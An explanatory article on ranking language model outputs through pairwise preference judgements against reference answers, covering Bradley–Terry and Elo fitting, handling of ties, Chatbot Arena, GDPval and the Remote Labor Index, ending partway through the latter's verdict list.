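# Ranking Model Outputs by Pairwise Preference Against a Reference Answer, and Validating the Ranking

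## What does it mean to rank model outputs by preference against a reference?

Preference ranking is a method for evaluating AI models. A judge, either a person or another language model, looks at two outputs for the same task and says which is better. Evaluators repeat this over many tasks and many pairs of models, convert the choices into one score per model, and sort the models by score. Often they also use a *reference*, which is an answer or piece of work fixed in advance as the standard for the task, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem or a report that a professional wrote for a client. Buyers pick models from public leaderboards based on such votes, and developers train models on the same kind of human judgement, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

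### From one question to a place in the ranking

Suppose two models are given this school problem: A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left? The reference answer is 34. Model A writes two lines of working and ends with 34. Model B multiplies correctly but subtracts incorrectly and ends with 44. A judge reads the question and both models' answers and picks A's. This is one *pairwise comparison*, a win for A and a loss for B. If the judge had no preference and the rules allowed it, the result would have been a *tie*.

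Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, ran this procedure on five benchmarks with known correct answers. A language model judge received a question and two answers, with a warning that either might be wrong, and had to name the one it was more confident in, so there were no ties. In one pair shown in the paper, a Claude model and a Qwen model both answered correctly, and the judge preferred Claude's answer, probably because Qwen had repeated its last sentence over and over. A pair is *non-discriminative* when both outputs are correct or both are incorrect, so the judge's preference has to depend on something other than correctness. About 58% of the comparisons in the study were non-discriminative, so losing a comparison is weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

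A single comparison provides very little information about two models, so evaluators collect many. On MMLU Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions from many subjects, Remeli and Hardt compared every pair among 12 models on 492 questions. That makes 66 pairs per question and roughly 30,000 comparisons in total.

The simplest summary of a set of pairwise comparisons is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses has a win rate of 40% if a tie counts for nothing, 50% if it counts as half a win, and 60% if it counts as a win. Published figures do not all follow the same rule. The win rate also depends on the opponent, so 70% against a weak model may be a worse result than 45% against a strong one.

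For this reason most rankings use a *strength score*, a number fitted to each competitor so that the differences between the numbers predict who wins. The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one competitor beats another equal the difference of their scores. The scores then determine the *ranking*. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models with a higher score. A's win over B on the bread rolls is one row among thousands, and it slightly raises A's score and lowers B's.

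### Three roles for the reference

The judge of the bakery problem never saw the number 34. If evaluators had shown it to the judge, a high rank would have meant something else.

The reference can be an *opponent*, meaning that it is one of the two outputs being compared and can lose. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) showed experts a model's work and a professional's work without labels and asked which was better. The model's win rate estimates how often an expert in the field would prefer its work to the professional's.

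The reference can also be a *visible standard*, which the judge sees while comparing two outputs. For example, the judge might read "correct answer: 34" and then compare only A and B, so the reference cannot lose. This takes less skill, because checking a number against 34 is easier than doing the sum. It works less well for tasks with many good answers, where an output may lose for differing from the standard even though it is no worse. In a related method, the grader has the reference but marks one answer at a time. Remeli and Hardt used a language model this way on two of their benchmarks, to decide whether a freely worded answer matched the known one. This method measures each model's share of correct answers and doesn't involve preferences.

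Finally, the reference can be a *withheld key*, a set of known correct answers that the judge doesn't see. The judge compares the outputs, and the evaluators fit the scores before using the key to compute the *accuracy ranking*, which orders the models by their share of correct answers. If the two rankings agree, the judge's preferences have tracked correctness. This was Remeli and Hardt's main design, and it tests the ranking method more than the models. It works only on tasks that have a key. They leave open whether preferences also track correctness on open-ended tasks, where most people would like to use them.

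Readers of a leaderboard can easily confuse the different roles a reference can play. A model that ranks first against a withheld answer key has done better than the other models, but it hasn't been compared with a professional. When the reference is a professional's report, a high win rate shows that expert readers often preferred the model's report, but nobody has checked its figures against a key. Some well-known rankings use no reference at all. On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, visitors type whatever they like, so nobody has fixed an answer in advance.

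### What "ground truth" covers

The literature often calls the reference "ground truth". The phrase fits some references much better than others.

It fits a verifiable answer. Subtraction gives 34 rolls left, regardless of who wrote the number down. Using such an answer still takes some care. Remeli and Hardt removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out a reply. This only works for questions that make sense without the options, unlike "which of these is the odd one out?" For the questions that remain, whether a reply is correct is a matter of fact.

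When the reference is a professional's accepted work, a model's output can be better than the reference, which is impossible when the reference is a correct numerical answer such as 34. The experts who supplied the tasks and deliverables for Patwardhan and colleagues had 14 years of experience on average, and each task went through at least three human reviews. Their work is therefore good evidence of what passes as competent in an occupation, but it isn't the only correct answer. Another competent accountant would have laid out a spreadsheet differently, and a third might prefer that version.

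Evaluators may also use a summary, translation or customer reply that a person has already written as the reference, simply because it is available. The writer may have been excellent, rushed or just average, and readers can't tell which from the label "human-written". If the reference is a mediocre summary, a model achieves little by beating it, and an output that differs from it may be an improvement.

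Only the verifiable answer can properly be called true. "Reference" is the safer word for the professional's work and the human-written text, and it is worth asking who wrote each one and who accepted it.

### Where the method comes from

Ranking by pairwise preference is about a century old. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities for which there is no ruler, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he started from the fact that an observer shown the same two specimens on different days will not always choose the same one. He used this inconsistency to measure the distance between specimens, placing them further apart on the scale the more reliably observers preferred one to the other. In his simplest case, a preference in 84 of 100 judgements puts two specimens about 1.4 units apart, where the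 unit is the spread of an observer's impressions of a single specimen. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that now carries their names, which uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's uses a normal one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied this model in the 1920s. According to Bradley's survey, *Paired Comparisons*, the method was used mainly in food technology, marketing research and sport. In language technology, Remeli and Hardt trace the practice to machine translation, citing work from 2014 in which researchers ranked translation systems by people's preferences between their translations.

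Chatbot Arena brought the method to the general public. It began collecting votes in April 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley and several other universities. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and then sees the names. Votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. By the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the total had passed 3 million. The site later became LMArena, then Arena, and is now a company. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

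IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 first on Arena's text leaderboard for 31 August to 6 September 2026, with 1507 ± 5 points, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 second, with 1505 ± 4. The points follow the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 means odds of 10 to 1, so a gap of 2 means the leader should win about 50.3% of decisive votes against the runner-up. Chiang and colleagues also define a more cautious rank, one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above the model's own, and under that rule the two models share first place.

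### Why compare, and what a comparison leaves out

Chiang and colleagues asked each visitor to choose the better of two answers rather than give a mark out of ten, because a large crowd will not apply one grading rubric consistently and choosing between two answers requires no rubric.

Chen and colleagues model a voter who perceives the quality of the two answers as $q_a$ and $q_b$ and has a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If the better answer falls short of $r$, the voter presses "both are bad". Otherwise the voter picks the better answer. If $q_a$ is 6 and $q_b$ is 5, a voter with a threshold of 4 votes for A, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though A is still better. The threshold therefore affects any verdict on a single answer, but not which answer is better.

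The threshold does move. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. Individual voters also grew harsher over time, so a change in the crowd cannot be the whole explanation. Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes was flat throughout 2024. The small model does not guarantee that result, because a higher threshold removes some comparisons from the decisive votes, and the share stays flat only if those comparisons would have gone much the same way as the ones that remain. The flat share is direct evidence for comparing outputs instead of scoring them.

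Strength scores based on these votes measure how much models have improved relative to one another, but not how often visitors reject both answers. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

A comparison shows which output is preferred, but not how good either one is. Adding 100 points to every score on a leaderboard would not change any prediction about who beats whom. Thurstone noted that the origin of his scale was arbitrary, and evaluators today fix the scale by choosing an *anchor*, a competitor whose score they set by convention. If model A had answered 44 rolls and model B had answered 4,000, A would probably have won. Even if every model in a ranking fails a task, one of them still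 comes first. Remeli and Hardt list the inability to detect "collective incompetence" among the method's limits.

Losses are just as hard to interpret, because a win rate counts them all equally, however bad the output was. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and in 23% of the ratings the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

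Using the reference as an opponent partly fixes this problem, because it adds a point of comparison that is not another AI model. An outsider learns more from hearing that a model ranks above a professional than that it ranks above last month's leading model. How much more depends on the quality of the professional's work. If that work was poor on a given task, a model can beat it and still produce something nobody should use. Patwardhan and colleagues do not account for the possibility of poor professional work in their estimates of time and cost savings.

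## How do comparisons become strength scores?

Suppose evaluators have made 100 comparisons for each pair among three competitors, with no ties. R is the reference, a professional's work, and A and B are models.

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against R | 30 | 70 |
| B against R | 20 | 80 |
| A against B | 60 | 40 |

R has won 150 of its 200 comparisons, A has won 90 and B has won 60, so R ranks first, A second and B third. It is harder to find one strength score per competitor that reproduces all three results as closely as possible.

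### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $s_i$. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

If R has strength 1 and A has strength 0.5, A should win 0.5/1.5 of their comparisons, or a third. The strength score is the natural logarithm of the strength, $\theta_i = \ln s_i$. The log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ then equal $\theta_i - \theta_j$, and the same probability becomes

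$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Strengths are easier to work with by hand, and most software fits the scores.

Any choice of strengths gives the observed results some probability, called the likelihood. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and the comparisons are independent, the likelihood is

$$L = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}\, p_{ji}^{\,w_{ji}}.$$

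In the example, the pair A and R contributes $p_{AR}^{30}(1-p_{AR})^{70}$. Evaluators choose the strengths that make $L$ as large as possible.

To find them, take the logarithm of $L$ and ask how it changes when $\theta_i$ rises a little. The pair $i$ and $j$ contributes a slope of $w_{ij} - n_{ij}p_{ij}$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between the two. At the maximum the slopes for each competitor add up to zero, so

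$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left side is $i$'s observed number of wins, and the right side is its expected number under the model. At the best fit, therefore, every competitor's expected wins equal its observed wins.

### Solving for the strengths

Writing $W_i$ for the total wins of $i$ and rearranging the condition gives

$$s_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j} n_{ij}/(s_i+s_j)}.$$

The unknown $s_i$ is on both sides of the equation, so there is no direct formula. Zermelo started from any positive strengths, put them into the right side, took the results as the new strengths and repeated. Each round increases the likelihood, which has only one maximum. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) used this update to rank research proposals at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from a language model's pairwise choices, stopping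 when no strength changed by more than one part in 100 million.

In the example, start with all three strengths at 1. The update for A is 90/(100/2 + 100/2) = 0.9. B gets 0.6 and R gets 1.5. Dividing all three by R's value puts R back at 1, A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. Further rounds give:

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.286 |
| 6 | 0.416 | 0.267 |
| 9 | 0.411 | 0.264 |

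More rounds don't change the third decimal place. The fit can be checked by computing the win rates it predicts.

| Pair | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against R | 29.1% | 30% |
| B against R | 20.9% | 20% |
| A against B | 60.9% | 60% |

A's expected wins are 29.1 + 60.9 = 90 and B's are 20.9 + 39.1 = 60, as the condition requires. The individual pairs are slightly off because two free numbers cannot match three results exactly. A's odds against R are 30 to 70 and B's are 20 to 80, which alone would imply that A beats B 63% of the time, but A actually won 60%. The fitted rate falls between the two, and the fit misses each of the three results by less than one comparison in 100, which is well within chance.

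The predicted win rates may not match the observed ones, because the fitted strengths depend only on the number of comparisons per pair and each competitor's total wins. Suppose that A had beaten R 40 times, B had beaten R 10 times, and A and B had split their comparisons evenly. The totals would still be 150, 90 and 60, so the strengths would be the same, but the model would now predict that A beats R 29% of the time, when A actually won 40%. A bad fit cannot be seen from the scores alone, so anyone publishing them should also compare predicted with observed win rates.

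### The anchor and the Elo scale

Multiplying every strength by 10 leaves every $p_{ij}$ unchanged, so the strengths need an anchor just as the scores do. In the example, the anchor is R, with a strength of 1. Ding and colleagues instead scaled their strengths to sum to 1. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena's anchor was an older open model, Mixtral 8x7B, with a fixed score of 1,114. Scores of 1,200 on two leaderboards are comparable only if the leaderboards share an anchor and enough comparisons.

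The Elo scale, on which 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, is named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo. With R at 1,000, the score of competitor $i$ is

$$E_i = 1000 + 400\log_{10}\frac{s_i}{s_R} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,(\theta_i - \theta_R).$$

A comes out at 845.4 and B at 768.6, so A is about 155 points below the professional and 77 points above B. To go back from points to a win rate, use

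$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_j-E_i)/400}}.$$

Natural-log scores need a conversion factor of $400/\ln 10$, or about 173.7, so A's score of −0.890 becomes −155. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives this factor from the 10-to-1 convention. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses the same factor but sets the origin at 1,500.

Some papers multiply by 400 instead, which is correct only if the scores are base-10 logarithms. Huang and colleagues print 400 times the score next to the natural-log form of the model. Taken literally, this would put A at 644 rather than 845, and a reader who then applied the 10-to-1 rule would conclude that A beats R 11% of the time, when the fitted figure is 29%. Chatbot Arena's own code, as reproduced in the blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), avoids the problem by multiplying the inputs to the fit by $\ln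 10$, so the fitted scores are already in base 10. A copy of the fitting code for BigCodeArena, a similar site for programming tasks, uses plain inputs of 1 and −1 and still multiplies by 400, which makes every gap 2.3 times too wide. Multiplying by 400 doesn't change the order of the models, but it does change the odds a reader would calculate from a gap, although Arena calls it purely cosmetic.

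### When finite scores exist

The likelihood does not always have a maximum. Finite scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. The example meets this condition because every competitor has beaten both of the others at least once.

The condition fails if we add a model C that has lost all 100 of its comparisons with R and has no other comparisons, because C then has no win over the group of A, B and R. With R at 1,000, a score of 200 for C gives 100 straight losses a probability of 37%. A score of −200 raises this to 90%, and −600 raises it to 99%. A lower score always fits better, so the best score is minus infinity, and the number a program prints depends on when its solver stops.

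C has no finite score because it has no wins. If it had also been compared with B and won a few times, its score would be finite even though it never beat R, because B has beaten R. In a star design, R is C's only opponent, so C needs at least one win against R to have a finite score.

The usual fix is to penalize extreme scores. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* subtracts $\lambda\sum_i\theta_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, with $\lambda = 0.01$. This is equivalent to a prior belief that scores lie near zero. Scorio, a software library for ranking, offers a version of each of its Bradley–Terry models with such a prior. When there is plenty of data, the penalty barely changes the scores. In the example, with R's score held at zero, it moves A and B by about 0.2 Elo points.

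C's score, however, depends heavily on the penalty. On the scale where R has 1,000 points, C scores about −151 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 190 with $\lambda = 0.1$. Adding one imaginary tie between C and R gives 79. All three scores are finite and far below R's, which is as much as we can conclude from 100 losses. The exact distance depends on the evaluators' choice, so they should report the penalty along with the score.

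### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, but they are common. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% of the votes were ties.

The most common way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win for each side. Chiang and colleagues adopted this method for Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site's code gives each decisive vote a weight of 2 and turns each tie into one win and one loss, each with a weight of 1. This doubles all the counts but produces the same scores as half wins would. The code also treats "both are bad" as an ordinary tie, so a visitor who finds two answers useless has the same effect on the scores as one who finds both excellent.

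Another option is to drop the ties. There are also models that give ties a probability of their own. In Davidson's model from 1970, a tie has probability

$$\frac{\nu\sqrt{s_is_j}}{s_i+s_j+\nu\sqrt{s_is_j}},$$

where $\nu$ measures how common ties are, and the odds between a win and a loss remain $s_i$ to $s_j$. In the Rao–Kupper model from 1967, a competitor has to be better by some margin before the judge notices. The probability of a win becomes $s_i/(s_i+\kappa s_j)$ with $\kappa \geq 1$, and whatever probability is left over goes to ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) extends this idea to Arena's votes with a separate margin for each pair of models.

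The choice matters. Suppose A's 100 comparisons with R had ended in 20 wins, 20 ties and 60 losses. Fitting this pair alone gives:

| Treatment of ties | A's gap to R, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | −147 |
| Dropped | −191 |
| Davidson | −191 |
| Rao–Kupper | −156 |

All of these ways of handling ties are valid. The gap that counts each tie as half a win predicts A's share of all available points, and the gap without ties predicts its share of decisive votes. Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the ties here because there is only one pair. With more competitors the two can differ, since Davidson's model also treats frequent ties between two competitors as evidence that they are close in strength.

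Tang and colleagues question that last assumption. They ran four rating systems on Arena votes in chronological order, predicting each vote before using it to update the ratings. Skipping the update after every draw improved the predictions by 0.5–3% on average, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help. Draws were also about as common between models with very different ratings as between models with similar ones, except at the largest gaps. They were 37% more common on questions that GPT-4.1 had rated as very easy, and 35% more common on those it had rated as highly objective. A draw may therefore be better evidence about the question than about the two models.

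The gains are small, and they come from systems that update after each vote, so they don't show which treatment of ties is best when all votes are fitted together. They are still evidence against reading a tie as proof of equal strength. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) also concluded that a stable ranking needs many more comparisons when ties are common. When they rounded the outputs of text classifiers to yes or no, 88% of the comparisons on one dataset became ties.

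### Updating after every vote

Chess federations don't refit every player's score after each game. In the original Elo system, which evaluators call online Elo, a player's rating changes only after that player's own games:

$$E_A \leftarrow E_A + K(S_A - p_{AR}).$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, $p_{AR}$ is the win probability predicted from the current ratings, and $K$ sets the step size. R's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With $K = 4$, the value used on Chatbot Arena, a model 155 points below R gains 2.8 points for a win and loses 1.2 for a defeat. If it wins 29% of the time, its gains and losses cancel out on average. Online Elo ratings therefore move towards the same scores as the joint fit but keep fluctuating around them.

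The score also depends on the order of the comparisons. In the 100 comparisons between A and R, with both starting at 1,000 and $K = 4$, A finishes roughly 150 points below R if its 30 wins come first, but only about 40 points below if its 70 losses come first, because recent results count for more. That makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between comparisons, and *am-ELO* (2025) rejects the online method for this reason.

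Online Elo can also make missing information hard to notice. Model C, with its 100 straight losses, would get an ordinary-looking score about 250 points below R. That gap comes entirely from $K$ and the starting ratings.

Chatbot Arena began with online Elo in 2023. Chiang and colleagues found the ratings too variable, so they shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the results. This gave stable scores, but the margins of error were too wide. In December 2023 they switched to a joint Bradley–Terry fit because they had the full history of votes and assumed that most models do not change. Under that assumption, they had to list different versions of the same product separately. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which had previously shared an entry, scored 1,201 and 1,152.

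### How Chatbot Arena fits its scores

The joint fit is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each row of data represents a pair of models, with a positive entry for one, a negative entry for the other and zeros elsewhere. The outcome is whether the first model won, and each row's weight is based on the number of votes with that outcome. The fitted coefficients are the strength scores. The code multiplies them by 400, adds 1,000 and shifts them all so that the anchor has its agreed score.

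Scores can vary even with the same votes and code. In 2024, a user named eduagarcia reported in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook* that the published scores didn't match a rerun on the same file of votes. The site's maintainers traced the discrepancy to numerical error in the solver. In the version of the code in circulation that August, the solver stops only at a tolerance of one in a million.

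LMArena has since replaced this code with an open-source package, Arena-Rank, which runs over 30 times faster and calculates margins of error from a formula instead of by resampling the votes. The regression also reweights votes because some models appear more often than others, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes include no ties, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes extra terms in the fit that correct for two biases in them.

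Each model then gets a raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread, which runs from its best rank to its worst. The best rank in Arena's spread is the cautious rank that Chiang and colleagues defined. The worst rank is the one the model would have if its true score were at the bottom of its margin of error and every other model's were at the top. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied.

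### TrueSkill and plain win rate

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed to match Xbox Live players, gives each competitor a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ instead of a single score. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), which uses it to rank language models, explains that an expected result reduces $\sigma$, while a surprising one moves $\mu$. The related Glicko system adds a similar measure of uncertainty to Elo. Both systems adjust newcomers' ratings more than those of competitors with a long record.

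*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) prefers TrueSkill for benchmarks that models join one at a time. In its Bradley–Terry fit, adding one new model raised the score of DeepSeek V3 from 1,963 to 1,981, while TrueSkill barely changed the scores of established models. However, the 18-point rise matters only if it changes the gaps between models, and TrueSkill's stability comes partly from giving new evidence little weight once $\sigma$ is small. Levtsov and Ustalov avoided both TrueSkill and Elo because their results depend on the order of the comparisons.

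The simplest alternative is the plain win rate, which is 75% for R, 45% for A and 30% for B. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, proves that the average win rate and the Bradley–Terry score always produce the same order when every pair of models meets equally often. With identical schedules, a stronger competitor has more expected wins, and at the maximum, expected wins equal observed wins. So in a balanced design, the Bradley–Terry model adds predictions for each pair but doesn't change the ranking. It helps with ranking when schedules differ. For example, A's win rate would be 60% if it had met only B, but 30% if it had met only R.

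### What comparisons of the methods found

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested four algorithms on two sets of human judgements. The first had 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. The second, SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, with just over 500 per model. The algorithms were Bradley–Terry, Elo, Glicko and a Markov chain method, in which imaginary walkers move between models and usually choose the winner of a comparison.

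They first took triples of models in which the first beat the second, and the second beat the third, in most of their comparisons, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. They then fitted each algorithm to 75% of the data and predicted how many comparisons each model would win in the rest. They scored these predictions with F1, which measures the overlap between predicted and actual wins and has a maximum of 1.

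| Algorithm | Triples kept, Arena | Triples kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM data, the predictions are nearly identical, and the Bradley–Terry ranking correlates at 0.98 with the ranking by win rate. On the uneven Arena data, that correlation falls to 0.91, and Elo predicts best. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo because its results depended heavily on $K$. Two Elo runs, each averaged over 10,000 shuffles of the SLAM data, also ranked the same two models in opposite orders. They recommend Bradley–Terry for controlled comparisons and Glicko for large, uneven ones.

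They attribute Bradley–Terry's low F1 on Arena to the fit overestimating models that rarely lose, such as GPT-4 Turbo, but the errors more likely come from individual pairings or from how they computed the predictions. GPT-4 Turbo has 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, which is plenty of data. A maximum-likelihood fit makes a model's expected wins equal its observed wins on the data used for the fit, and the two should also nearly match on a random quarter of the same votes.

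Tang and colleagues got the opposite result for Elo. They used Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each vote to predict whether the next vote would be a win, loss or draw. Elo trailed the other three by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and those three were nearly level. On votes about image questions, for example, Elo predicted 42.8% correctly and the others about 47%.

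The two studies disagree about Elo's accuracy partly because they measured different things, and Bradley–Terry had no clear lead in prediction in either. The better reason to prefer a joint fit for models that don't change is that the order of the votes doesn't affect the scores, up to the precision of the solver.

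## What part does the reference play in the comparison?

GDPval uses a professional's work as an opponent, like R in the worked example. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from freelance projects, has two measures. One compares a model's work with a freelancer's. For the other, judges compare two models' work with each other and can see the freelancer's work as they do so. The benchmark's developers call the two measures "fully compatible", but their published scores don't support this.

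### GDPval: the professional as opponent

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has released 220, five per occupation. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the work a professional produced in response. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write the procedure for managing guest reservations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

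To grade a model, Patwardhan and colleagues had it attempt every task three times and had three experts from the task's occupation compare each attempt with a professional's work, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes roughly a working year of expert time. All nine comparisons on a task use the same professional's work, so if that work was unusually good or bad, all nine results shift together.

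The experts saw the deliverables without labels, but the content could still reveal who had made them. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but didn't change the content. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model's work could have marked it down for being AI or been impressed by it, and the direction of any such bias is unknown. Even imperfect blinding helps, because an expert who doesn't know which deliverable is the professional's can't simply treat that one as correct.

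### How far the experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model, 0 if the expert preferred the professional and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$ on the same output is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|,$$

averaged over all pairs of verdicts. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement. Two experts agreed 71% of the time by this measure. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

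The five-point difference is larger than it looks because random choices would agree 50% of the time. Expert agreement is about 21 points above chance, and the automated grader's is about 16, or three quarters as much. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheap substitute but still recommends human experts. It also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, for example those that require finding music online, since the grader has no internet access.

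Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak outputs are easier to tell apart from human work, but chance agreement also accounts for some of the effect. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%. If experts voted for it at random 12.5% of the time, with no ties, they would agree on 78% of outputs without looking at any of them. An agreement figure therefore means little without knowing how lopsided the results were. The Remote Labor Index is a more extreme case.

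### From 47.6% to about 74%

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better. In Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, the top model reaches about 74% on the same measure, and several models are above what the poster calls the 50% parity line.

Both figures count a tie as a success, so 50% does not mark parity. Two equally good competitors who tie in 10% of their comparisons would each win 45%, and each would have 55% wins plus ties. A model at exactly 50% is therefore behind the professional unless there are no ties. The model at 74% probably won more often than it lost, because it lost only about 26% of its comparisons and nearly half would have to be ties for its wins to fall that low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, charts the win rate without ties by default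 and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

### Ranking models on GDPval without human experts

A working year of expert time per model is too much for a leaderboard that adds models every week, so the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval's tasks itself and uses language models as judges. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the first version, GDPval-AA, in which two models did the same task and Gemini 3 Pro declared a win, a loss or a tie. The strength scores came from these comparisons between models.

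The second version brought the human back as the anchor. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 and replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of leading models. The gaps to 1,000 can be turned into win rates with the usual formula:

| Model | Score | Implied win rate against the human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,818 | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,638 | 97.5% |
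| GPT-5.5 | 1,531 | 95.5% |

These rates are far above the 74% that human experts gave the best model on the poster. Some of the gap may come from newer models and a setup that gives them more steps to finish a task. But it is hard to believe that a professional with years of experience would lose 99 times out of 100 when other professionals are judging, and the Remote Labor Index, discussed below, gives a specific reason to distrust the gap.

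The current version has dropped the human anchor again. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 instead. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are 25 to 27 points, so the scores don't establish the order of these three. Opus 5.5's score implies that it should beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time, but the score alone doesn't show how it compares with a human professional.

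Artificial Analysis has also dropped GDPval-AA from version 5.0 of its overall index of model ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The test had the largest weight in the index in June 2026, at 20%, and a weight of 10% in version 4.3. The knowledge-work test with the most weight is now AA-Briefcase, which combines pairwise comparisons between models with pass-or-fail checks on each deliverable. Its anchor is GPT-5.5 at medium effort, with a score of 1,000. Readers who remember that 1,000 represented a human professional in June could easily misread the new scale.

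### The Remote Labor Index: a freelancer in two roles

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI developed it. The projects include architectural plans, animated videos, product designs, music and small games. Each has a written brief, any files needed, and the deliverable that a professional produced. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5), and the median price was $200.

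These projects are harder for AI than GDPval's because they are longer and many require 3D models, video or sound. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. A low score on this benchmark is therefore consistent with a high one on GDPval.

The main measure is the *automation rate*. A judge reads the brief, looks at the freelancer's deliverable and the AI's, and chooses one of three verdicts on the AI's work:

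1. It doesn't meet the brief as well as the freelancer's work, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
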